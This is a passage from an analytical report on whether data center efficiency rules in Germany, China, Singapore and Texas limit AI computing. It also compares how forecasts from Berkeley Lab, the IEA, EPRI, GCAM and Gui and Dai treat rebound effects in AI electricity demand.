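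Compliance has also been poor. Germany's first register of data centers, published in August 2026, named 319 sites, and another 166 reported anonymously. Burtscher compares this with an estimated 2,000 sites that had to report, which would put the response rate at about a quarter. The true rate may be higher, because the estimate counts data centers above 100 kW, while the Act's threshold is 300 kW. Operators who did not report may well be less efficient than those who did, so the register probably makes German data centers look more efficient than they are.

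### PUE ceilings in China and Singapore

China and Singapore also set PUE targets. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* puts the targets of China, Singapore and Germany at around 1.2 to 1.3. China sets different targets for warmer and cooler regions. A single national ceiling would give operators a reason to build where the air is cold. Adjusting it for climate weakens that incentive, so the Chinese program to place data centers in western provinces has to rely on other attractions, such as plentiful power.

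Chinese developers' location decisions therefore reflect several policies, along with American export controls on chips. No study has separated the effect of the PUE ceilings from the rest. For developers short of chips, though, a PUE ceiling should save electricity without adding computing, as its supporters want.

Singapore went further by making permission to build depend on efficiency. It paused new data centers and then awarded capacity to efficient designs. Under such a system, developers will spend heavily on efficiency if they cannot build otherwise.

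The Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) reports a similar proposal from Germany's Green party, a motion to give especially efficient and sustainable data centers priority for grid connections. Priority could be worth far more to a developer than the electricity saved by an efficient design. At the pace of the record site, connecting a year earlier is worth as much as a 2.3-fold increase in computing, so almost any developer short of power would install better cooling to get priority.

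A rule that gives efficient data centers priority for grid connections might only change who gets connected, without reducing the number of connections. In Europe the average PUE is 1.36 for all reporting data centers and 1.21 for those above 10 MW, so the largest operators would tend to get priority. Giving the same power to sites with a PUE of 1.21 instead of 1.36 would support 12% more IT power, and that power would go to the companies most likely to use it for frontier AI.

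### Why a ratio does not cap computing

The computing a site can do is

computing = (total power ÷ PUE) × computing per unit of IT power.

A PUE limit restricts only one of the three terms in this equation, and lowering that term raises the result. It does not restrict the number of sites.

Germany's efficiency targets would still allow data centers' total power needs to grow. At the current average PUE of 1.43, the country's 2 GW of IT power needs about 2.9 GW in total. By 2030, every existing site might just meet the bill's limit of 1.4 while another 2 GW of IT power opens at 1.2. The old sites would then need 2.8 GW and the new ones 2.4 GW, for a total of 5.2 GW. Every operator would comply and the national average PUE would fall to 1.3, but the power needed would rise by about 80%. Even with a perfect PUE of 1.0 everywhere, 4 GW of IT power would need 40% more power than the country's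 data centers can draw today.

A forecast for the economy ministry puts German data centers' electricity use at about 80 TWh a year by 2045, four times what they use now. The bill's only requirement that grows with consumption is that, from 2030, operators match all their electricity use with renewable power. They only have to match the totals over time, so the renewable power they buy doesn't have to be available when they use electricity.

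A regulator can limit both PUE and power, but the result depends on which power it limits. For example, a site that draws 100 MW at a PUE of 1.4 has 71.4 MW for computing. The table shows what happens when a new rule lowers the site's PUE to 1.2 and its developer wants to run as many chips as it can.

| Rule combined with the PUE limit | Total draw | IT power | Change in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
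| No limit on power | As much as the developer can get | Total draw ÷ 1.2 | No upper limit |
| Total draw capped at 100 MW | 100 MW | 83.3 MW | +17% |
| IT power capped at 71.4 MW | 85.7 MW | 71.4 MW | None |

If a permit caps a data center's total power draw, a tighter PUE limit increases computing, as at any power-limited site. If the permit caps IT power instead, the same improvement in PUE saves 14 MW. A government that wants lower PUE to reduce electricity use should therefore cap IT power in its permits, while one that wants more AI from a strained grid should cap total draw.

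Neither cap stops computing from growing, because chips' performance per watt improves by about 40% a year. To hold a site's computing steady while its operator kept buying the newest chips, a regulator would have to lower the power cap by about 29% every year, and none of the efficiency rules described here does this.

### The argument that PUE rules reward growth

*The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI*, by the legal scholars Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, argues that PUE targets in European rules not only permit expansion but encourage it, which the paper calls an "efficiency paradox." Operators get no credit for improving their servers or software. To keep their scores improving, they have to rebuild their cooling systems, which makes sense mainly at larger, denser sites. A company can keep adding facilities while its average PUE stays level or falls.

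The first part of the argument is sound, as an example shows. A site with 100 MW of IT power and 20 MW of overhead has a PUE of 1.2. If its operator improves the software so that the same work needs only 80 MW of IT power, cooling needs fall less than proportionally, and overhead drops to 18 MW. The site then draws 98 MW instead of 120 MW, a cut of 18%, but its PUE rises to 1.225, above the German limit of 1.2. If the operator fills the freed capacity with new work, consumption returns to 120 MW and the site complies again.

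The claim that PUE rules cause operators to expand has less support. The paper's central diagram is an illustration, not a plot of measurements, and the paper sets no date for when efficiency gains would run out. It also gives no example of a company enlarging a site to improve its PUE. Large sites do have lower PUEs on average, but companies have far stronger reasons to build them, since electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing and demand has been growing several-fold a year. The incentive in the example is real, but it probably matters most at sites close to the PUE limit that are having trouble finding customers.

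The paper's remedies would not limit growth either. It proposes that operators disclose the trade-off between saving electricity and saving water, and that regulators compare efficiency gains with a baseline that accounts for local water shortages and monitor diminishing returns and side effects over time. The public would learn more about each site, but an operator could comply with all of these measures and still double its computing.

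Defenders of PUE limits can reply that the rules still cut waste. If Germany's next 2 GW of IT power opens at a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.3, it will need 0.2 GW less. At full load all year, that saves nearly 1.8 TWh, almost a tenth of what German data centers now consume. Bringing a 10 MW server hall from 1.6 to 1.4 saves 2 MW, and an ordinary company has little reason to spend the saving on more computers. Critics who want less electricity used for the same computing should welcome both results, though neither limits AI.

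Regulators could also measure something other than overhead. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, advises against using PUE to judge a data center's efficiency, because servers cause most of the environmental damage. It has developed a broader set of indicators. A rule that rewarded useful work per unit of electricity would remove the perverse result in the software example. But it would push operators toward newer chips, which add far more computing per megawatt than better cooling does, so it could be worse than an overhead rule for slowing frontier AI.

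### Limits on connections and pauses on building

Governments can also restrict building directly. Limits on new grid connections, such as those around Dublin, stop developers from adding power in a particular place, and moratoriums stop them from adding sites. Both restrict total power, which PUE rules do not. In Germany, the Left party has introduced a motion asking parliament to stop what it calls the unplanned expansion of data centers. The Bundestag's economic committee considered the motion at a hearing in October 2026.

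The effect of a connection limit depends on whether developers can get around it. Where developers can build their own gas plants, as in Texas, a rule that covers only grid connections may change where the electricity comes from more than how much computing gets built. It may also raise fuel use if developers buy the turbines they can get soonest instead of the most efficient ones.

Texas's two-month halt to gas-plant permits postponed approvals but did not reduce what developers asked for, since the state approved a greatly enlarged plant for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus soon after the halt ended. The pause may not have delayed the data centers either, because construction can continue while a power permit is pending.

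If a two-month pause did delay a frontier site by two months, the developer would lose about as much as a power-limited developer gains by cutting its PUE from 1.3 to 1.13, since the record site's power grows by 15% in that time. A longer or broader pause, such as the halt to all data center permits that the state's governor-elect has promised, would have a much larger effect than any PUE rule.

Developers can respond to a state's pause on new data centers by building elsewhere. OpenAI's Stargate program has sites in several states, and its developers could shift new construction away from a state that stopped allowing it, with some delay. A pause in one state is more likely to move frontier computing than to prevent it. Pauses across many states at once would be harder to avoid. No study has measured how much AI computing any connection limit or moratorium has prevented rather than moved.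 A reliable study would have to follow individual projects after a refusal to see whether they reappeared elsewhere.

### Rules that require flexible load

Texas is also among the places that require flexible load. Such a rule limits power for only a few hours a year, so it reduces computing only slightly. In the middle case of the Duke University estimates, a 1 GW data center would give up 0.5% of its energy, or 44 GWh a year. If computing fell by the same 0.5%, the loss would equal about two days of growth at the record site's pace.

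The loss could be smaller still if the site slowed only its least urgent jobs or ran on batteries. A bigger factor is whether the grid company offers an earlier connection in return. Without one, the obligation would slow the developer slightly, but even a month's head start would more than outweigh the lost computing for years.

Germany's bill takes a much weaker approach. Companies planning an investment of more than €100 million would first have to assess energy-saving options, including ways to make their demand more flexible. At the roughly $38 million per megawatt that Abilene cost, an AI site of only about 3 MW would reach that threshold. But a company could still build an inflexible data center, because the bill would require only the assessment. Where the project needs a permit, the authorities would only have to check that the company had made it.

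## Models and forecasts of computing and electricity demand

Grid companies and governments have to plan for data centers before anyone can measure what efficiency rules achieve, so they rely on models. Most of these models amount to one multiplication:

electricity = computing × IT electricity per unit of computing × PUE.

Better chips and software reduce the electricity used per computation, and better facilities reduce overhead. The models differ mainly in how they treat the amount of computing. If a modeler fixes that amount in advance, a 10% cut in electricity per computation reduces total electricity use by 10%. The model therefore assumes zero rebound, even if developers would in practice respond by computing more.

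### Forecasts that count chips

In its 2024 report, Berkeley Lab projected that American data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity. Smith and colleagues updated the forecast in June 2026. Their main estimate is 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030, which would be 11.8% of American electricity. Their full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh.

Some models of data center electricity demand start with market researchers' forecasts of how many servers manufacturers will ship each year. They use these shipments and an assumed working life, five years for servers with AI chips, to estimate the number of machines in use. They multiply that number by each machine's average power draw, add storage and networking equipment, and multiply the total by a modeled power usage effectiveness (PUE).

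Every scenario uses the same PUE values. The national average falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030, while AI facilities barely improve, from 1.145 to 1.136. Because the forecast takes the number of chips as an input, lowering the 2030 national average to 1.2 would reduce forecast consumption that year from 649 to 573 TWh. If every site were instead at its power limit and had spare chips, consumption would stay at 649 TWh and IT power would rise by 13%.

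That assumption is reasonable when chips are the binding constraint. Smith and colleagues report that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each chip, currently limits the market. But they do not model changes in grid power availability, so their forecast cannot show the effect of efficiency if electricity were scarcer than chips.

The same method treats better chips in the opposite way, because it tracks watts rather than calculations. Smith and colleagues assume that future high-end chips will draw as much power as Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation model. If a new chip did twice as much work with that power, computing would double but the electricity forecast would not change, which amounts to assuming a rebound of 100%.

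One scenario raises forecast consumption to 782 TWh by assuming that inference servers reach 30% utilization by 2030 instead of 20% and draw more power when idle. The higher utilization alone would raise a server's average draw from 36% to 44% of its rated power, so the server would do 50% more work with 22% more electricity. The scenario holds shipments constant, although companies with busier servers might buy fewer of them.

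Analysts who forecast chip shipments presumably allow for buyers' response to cheaper computing, so models that use their forecasts may already include some rebound. These forecasts can change substantially, though. Smith and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 are as little as half the earlier ones, while projected revenue has risen, because the market is moving toward fewer, more powerful chips.

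The International Energy Agency (IEA) also estimates demand by counting servers. Its 2025 report, *Energy demand from AI*, forecasts global data center consumption of about 945 TWh in 2030, and its 2026 update forecasts 950 TWh. For the United States, the 2025 forecast implies about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab's latest figure. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments. The gap is larger than the savings possible from more efficient facilities, since even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would reduce their forecast by only 172 TWh.

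### Forecasts that count building projects

In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues base their projections on state-level data on data centers that are operating, under construction or planned. They project that American data centers will have 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity in 2030 and use 380 to 790 TWh, or 9% to 17% of the country's electricity. The range is about 60% higher than EPRI's 2024 projection and includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out.

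The scenarios differ in how many projects get finished. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low case includes most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium case includes every site under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning.

The researchers account for efficiency when they convert capacity into electricity use. Their figures imply that an average site, including its cooling, draws about 70% to 80% of its nominal IT capacity. Better cooling would lower that percentage but would not add projects to the list or fit more chips into the listed ones, so the rebound is again zero.

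A project list indirectly reflects electricity shortages, because a developer that cannot get power may never finish building. Blanford and colleagues see developers moving to states such as Ohio and Indiana partly for access to power. But the scenarios do not separate projects that fail for lack of electricity from those that fail for lack of money or permits. Needing fewer megawatts could help only the first group.

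### How far the IEA thinks efficiency can go

The IEA's 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, examines whether efficiency can moderate AI's electricity use. It reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google cut the energy used by a typical text prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Much of the gain came from software, which companies can improve without buying new equipment. Leading chips have improved by 30% to 40% a year, though progress is gradually slowing.

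Facility improvements offer smaller and slower efficiency gains. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its total electricity use by about a quarter, but the IEA expects inefficient buildings to remain in use for years.

Despite these gains, AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA expects their consumption to more than triple between 2025 and 2030, to around 465 TWh. Ordinary chatbot questions cannot explain this growth. Ten billion text prompts a day, at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what all data centers consumed in 2025.

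The IEA points to more energy-intensive uses, including video, reasoning models and agents. It estimates that chips use about 0.05 watt-hours to produce a short text with a medium-sized model, and about 50 watt-hours when an agent uses reasoning to complete a task. Ten billion of these agent tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year, more than a third of all data center consumption in 2025. The IEA concludes that electricity use will keep rising in the near term even if efficiency continues to improve rapidly.

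It names the Jevons paradox as one reason for the growth but does not estimate how much the paradox contributes. Agents and reasoning models use more electricity because they do more, and companies might have launched them even if computing had stayed more expensive.

The IEA's forecasts also leave the paradox out. Its High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for digital services as its central projection but uses about 970 TWh of electricity in 2035, over 15% less. This is a useful estimate of potential savings, but not a prediction, because greater efficiency could increase demand.

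He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, show how a modeler can include the response. They study the energy that AI saves or adds in offices, factories and freight, not in data centers. If efficiency cuts the energy per unit of activity by a share η and activity then grows by a share ε, energy use changes by

(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1.

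If efficiency gains cut electricity use by a fraction η, the saving disappears when demand for computing services rises by a fraction ε equal to η ÷ (1 − η). In the IEA's case, a 15% saving would vanish if demand rose by about 18%. The value of ε is hard to choose. A study by He and colleagues found no rebound estimates specific to AI in the sectors it covered, so it used older research on transport, manufacturing and buildings.

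### AI in an energy-economy model

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links the economy, energy markets, land use and emissions. Researchers use GCAM for long-range climate scenarios. In the extended model, demand for computing responds to national income and the price of computing. Electricity use equals the amount of computing times the energy per calculation, including cooling and other overhead.

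In the baseline, energy per calculation never improves, and American AI data centers use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, about 10% of the country's electricity. When Kim and colleagues varied the price elasticity between −0.2 and −1.2, electricity use changed by less than 5% from the baseline. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased mid-century use by about 150%. They conclude that price-based policies alone would have limited influence.

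The price effect is small because Kim and colleagues tested it with efficiency frozen, and an elasticity only matters if the price changes. If demand in the model follows the usual constant-elasticity formula, a result within 5% means the price of computing moved by only about 10% from its starting level.

The actual price of computing falls much faster. The performance of AI chips per dollar and per watt has improved by about 40% a year, or 29-fold in a decade. At an elasticity of −0.2, a price cut that large would double the amount of computing and reduce electricity use by 93%. At −1.2, computing would rise 57-fold and electricity use would double. The choice of elasticity would therefore make a 29-fold difference, rather than the 5% it seemed to make, before counting any growth in income.

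The elasticities are also assumptions. Kim and colleagues took the price range from studies of internet services and Bitcoin adoption, which support values of −0.2 to −0.7. Most estimates from AI sales are larger in magnitude, but they include customers who switched from competing sellers. The income elasticities come from other service industries, where comparable studies suggest 1.6 to 2.0. Even the baseline value of 2.5 is above that range, so the 150% result shows what would happen if demand for AI grew far faster with income than demand for those services has.

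Kim and colleagues also tested improving efficiency. In their rapid case, computing per unit of energy doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, slightly slower than the leading chips have improved. Electricity use then falls so low that they call the result implausible and treat it only as a limit for stress tests. This is probably because better chips in the model save electricity without becoming cheaper to buy, so demand for computing rises too little to offset the savings. In their slow case, efficiency improves by about 180% per decade, which still reduces electricity use, but income growth outweighs this effect sooner.

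The model also leaves out the limits on individual sites. In GCAM, a market can always supply more electricity at some price. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.3 to 1.1 cuts the cost of computing by only about 1.2%, so a price elasticity of −0.7 gives less than 1% more computing. At a power-limited site, the same improvement allows 18% more computing. GCAM will therefore understate the extra computing that efficiency gains allow wherever electricity, rather than money, is the limit.

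The model also leaves out competition between developers. It has one AI sector, whose growth depends on national income. But a company may build a larger training cluster because its rival is building one, without waiting for the economy to grow, and it may put all its savings from efficiency into more computing. Kim and colleagues describe their scenarios as relevant to a "post-AGI" economy, in which AI matches people at most tasks. Demand for computing in such an economy might differ greatly from demand for internet service.

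### A model of the developer's choice

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a policymaker who chooses how much renewable power to provide for an AI developer. The developer then picks the capability *x* of the AI system it will build, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best performance attainable at the time. Reaching *x* takes *x*ᵐ units of computing, each of which needs *k* units of energy. Customers will pay θ*x*ⁿ. The developer uses the renewable power first and buys any further energy from the grid, which is dirtier and more expensive.

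The outcome depends on whether value grows faster than energy needs. If it grows at least as fast (*n* ≥ *m*), a developer with little clean power may build only what that power can support. Capability then grows with the clean power supply until, at some threshold, the developer jumps to the frontier and buys the remaining energy from the grid, so extra clean power can increase emissions. If value grows more slowly (*n* < *m*), energy costs restrain the developer, and more clean power raises capability gradually.

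A better cooling system or chip lowers *k*, and the effect depends on the developer's position. If clean power limits the developer's size, it can run *y* ÷ *k* units of computing on a supply of *y*. A 10% cut in *k* then gives it 11% more computing and leaves its energy use unchanged, as at a power-limited site. Efficiency gains and new clean capacity can substitute for each other here, although only new capacity adds to the supply. Lower energy needs also make the jump to the frontier cheaper, so an efficiency gain can trigger the jump without any new power plants.

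A developer that has reached the frontier cannot build anything better in this model, so its energy use falls by the full 10%.

Between these positions, a developer can buy more energy but finds it too expensive to expand. If the developer maximizes profit, the elasticity of computing with respect to its cost in the model is *m* ÷ (*m* − *n*), which is always above 1. Since energy is the only cost, every efficiency gain in this position leads to backfire.

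In Gui and Dai's third example, which uses European data, the developer stops at a capability of 0.585. Cutting *k* by about 23% moves the developer to the frontier, provided that clean power grows to match. By the model's equations, computing then rises 3.75-fold and energy use rises from about 83 to 240 TWh, a rebound of over 900%. The implied elasticity is about 5, several times the estimates based on AI sales.

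Including other costs would change the size of the rebound, though Gui and Dai argue that it would not change the boundary between the two kinds of market. If electricity were 8% of the cost of computing, the same elasticity of 5 would produce a rebound of about 40% from better facilities. Better chips and software would still cause backfire, because they also reduce the other costs.

In the American example, by contrast, the developer builds at the frontier with or without clean power. Frontier capability is worth $109 billion to the developer, and the energy for it would cost about $29 billion at grid prices, so grid energy would have to cost nearly four times as much to change that decision. A rule that raised the cost of computing by a percent or two would not change the developer's plans. Better efficiency would save energy without adding computing, but only because the model sets a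 ceiling on capability.

Gui and Dai also model two developers competing on price. Competition cuts the developers' profit margins and makes them more sensitive to energy costs, which suggests that rivalry does not always speed up building. But both still build at the frontier if the market is valuable enough. In the paper's American example, the threshold is about $170 billion, and Gui and Dai cite American AI investment of $286 billion in 2025. The model leaves out the advantage of reaching a capability before a rival.

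The calibration is rough, and Gui and Dai call their examples illustrations. They estimate the value exponent *n* from three annual observations for each region. Only the United States keeps the same market classification under every estimation method they tried, while China and Europe can switch from one type to the other.

### Comparing the assumptions

The last column of the table describes a gain from better facilities, with everything else in the model unchanged.

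| Model | What sets the amount of computing | Where efficiency enters | Limit on electricity | Effect of a lower PUE on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues (Berkeley Lab), US to 2030 | Forecast chip and server shipments | Server power and PUE | None | None |
| IEA, world to 2035 | Forecast server shipments | Software, hardware and PUE | Indirect, through assumed delays | None |
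| Blanford and colleagues (EPRI), US to 2030 | Share of planned projects completed | Electricity per unit of IT capacity | Indirect, through unfinished projects | None |
| Kim and colleagues (GCAM), US to 2050 | National income and price | Energy per calculation | None | Very small increase |
| Gui and Dai, one period | Developer's profit | Energy per unit of computing | On clean power only | Increase, or none at the frontier |

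These models give different estimates of rebound because they use different assumptions about what limits computing. Neither averaging their results nor finding that several forecasts agree would settle how much rebound occurs. The Berkeley Lab, IEA and EPRI forecasts all show efficiency gains saving electricity in full, but none of the three organizations tested whether rebound would offset some of the savings.

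The models also provide little information about the pace of frontier AI. In the GCAM baseline, electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050 and energy per calculation is constant, so computing must grow at the same rate as electricity use, about 3.5% a year. By contrast, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

The IEA's forecast implies that computing will grow faster than electricity use. If electricity use by AI-focused data centers triples in five years while computing per watt improves by 30% to 40% a year, their computing rises 11-fold to 16-fold. That is about 60% to 75% a year, much slower than recent growth in AI chip sales. The IEA expects slower growth in electricity use partly because of shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. If turbines and grid connections are the most limiting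 of these, efficiency gains would add computing that the forecast leaves out.

Even a correct industry total would not show how much computing goes to frontier developers. Smith and colleagues expect training to fall from about 35% of AI servers' power draw in 2024 to 20% in 2030, but they do not break that share down by company. Gui and Dai model a single developer's decision, but they fix the frontier at 1 and study one period, so their model cannot represent how fast the frontier moves.
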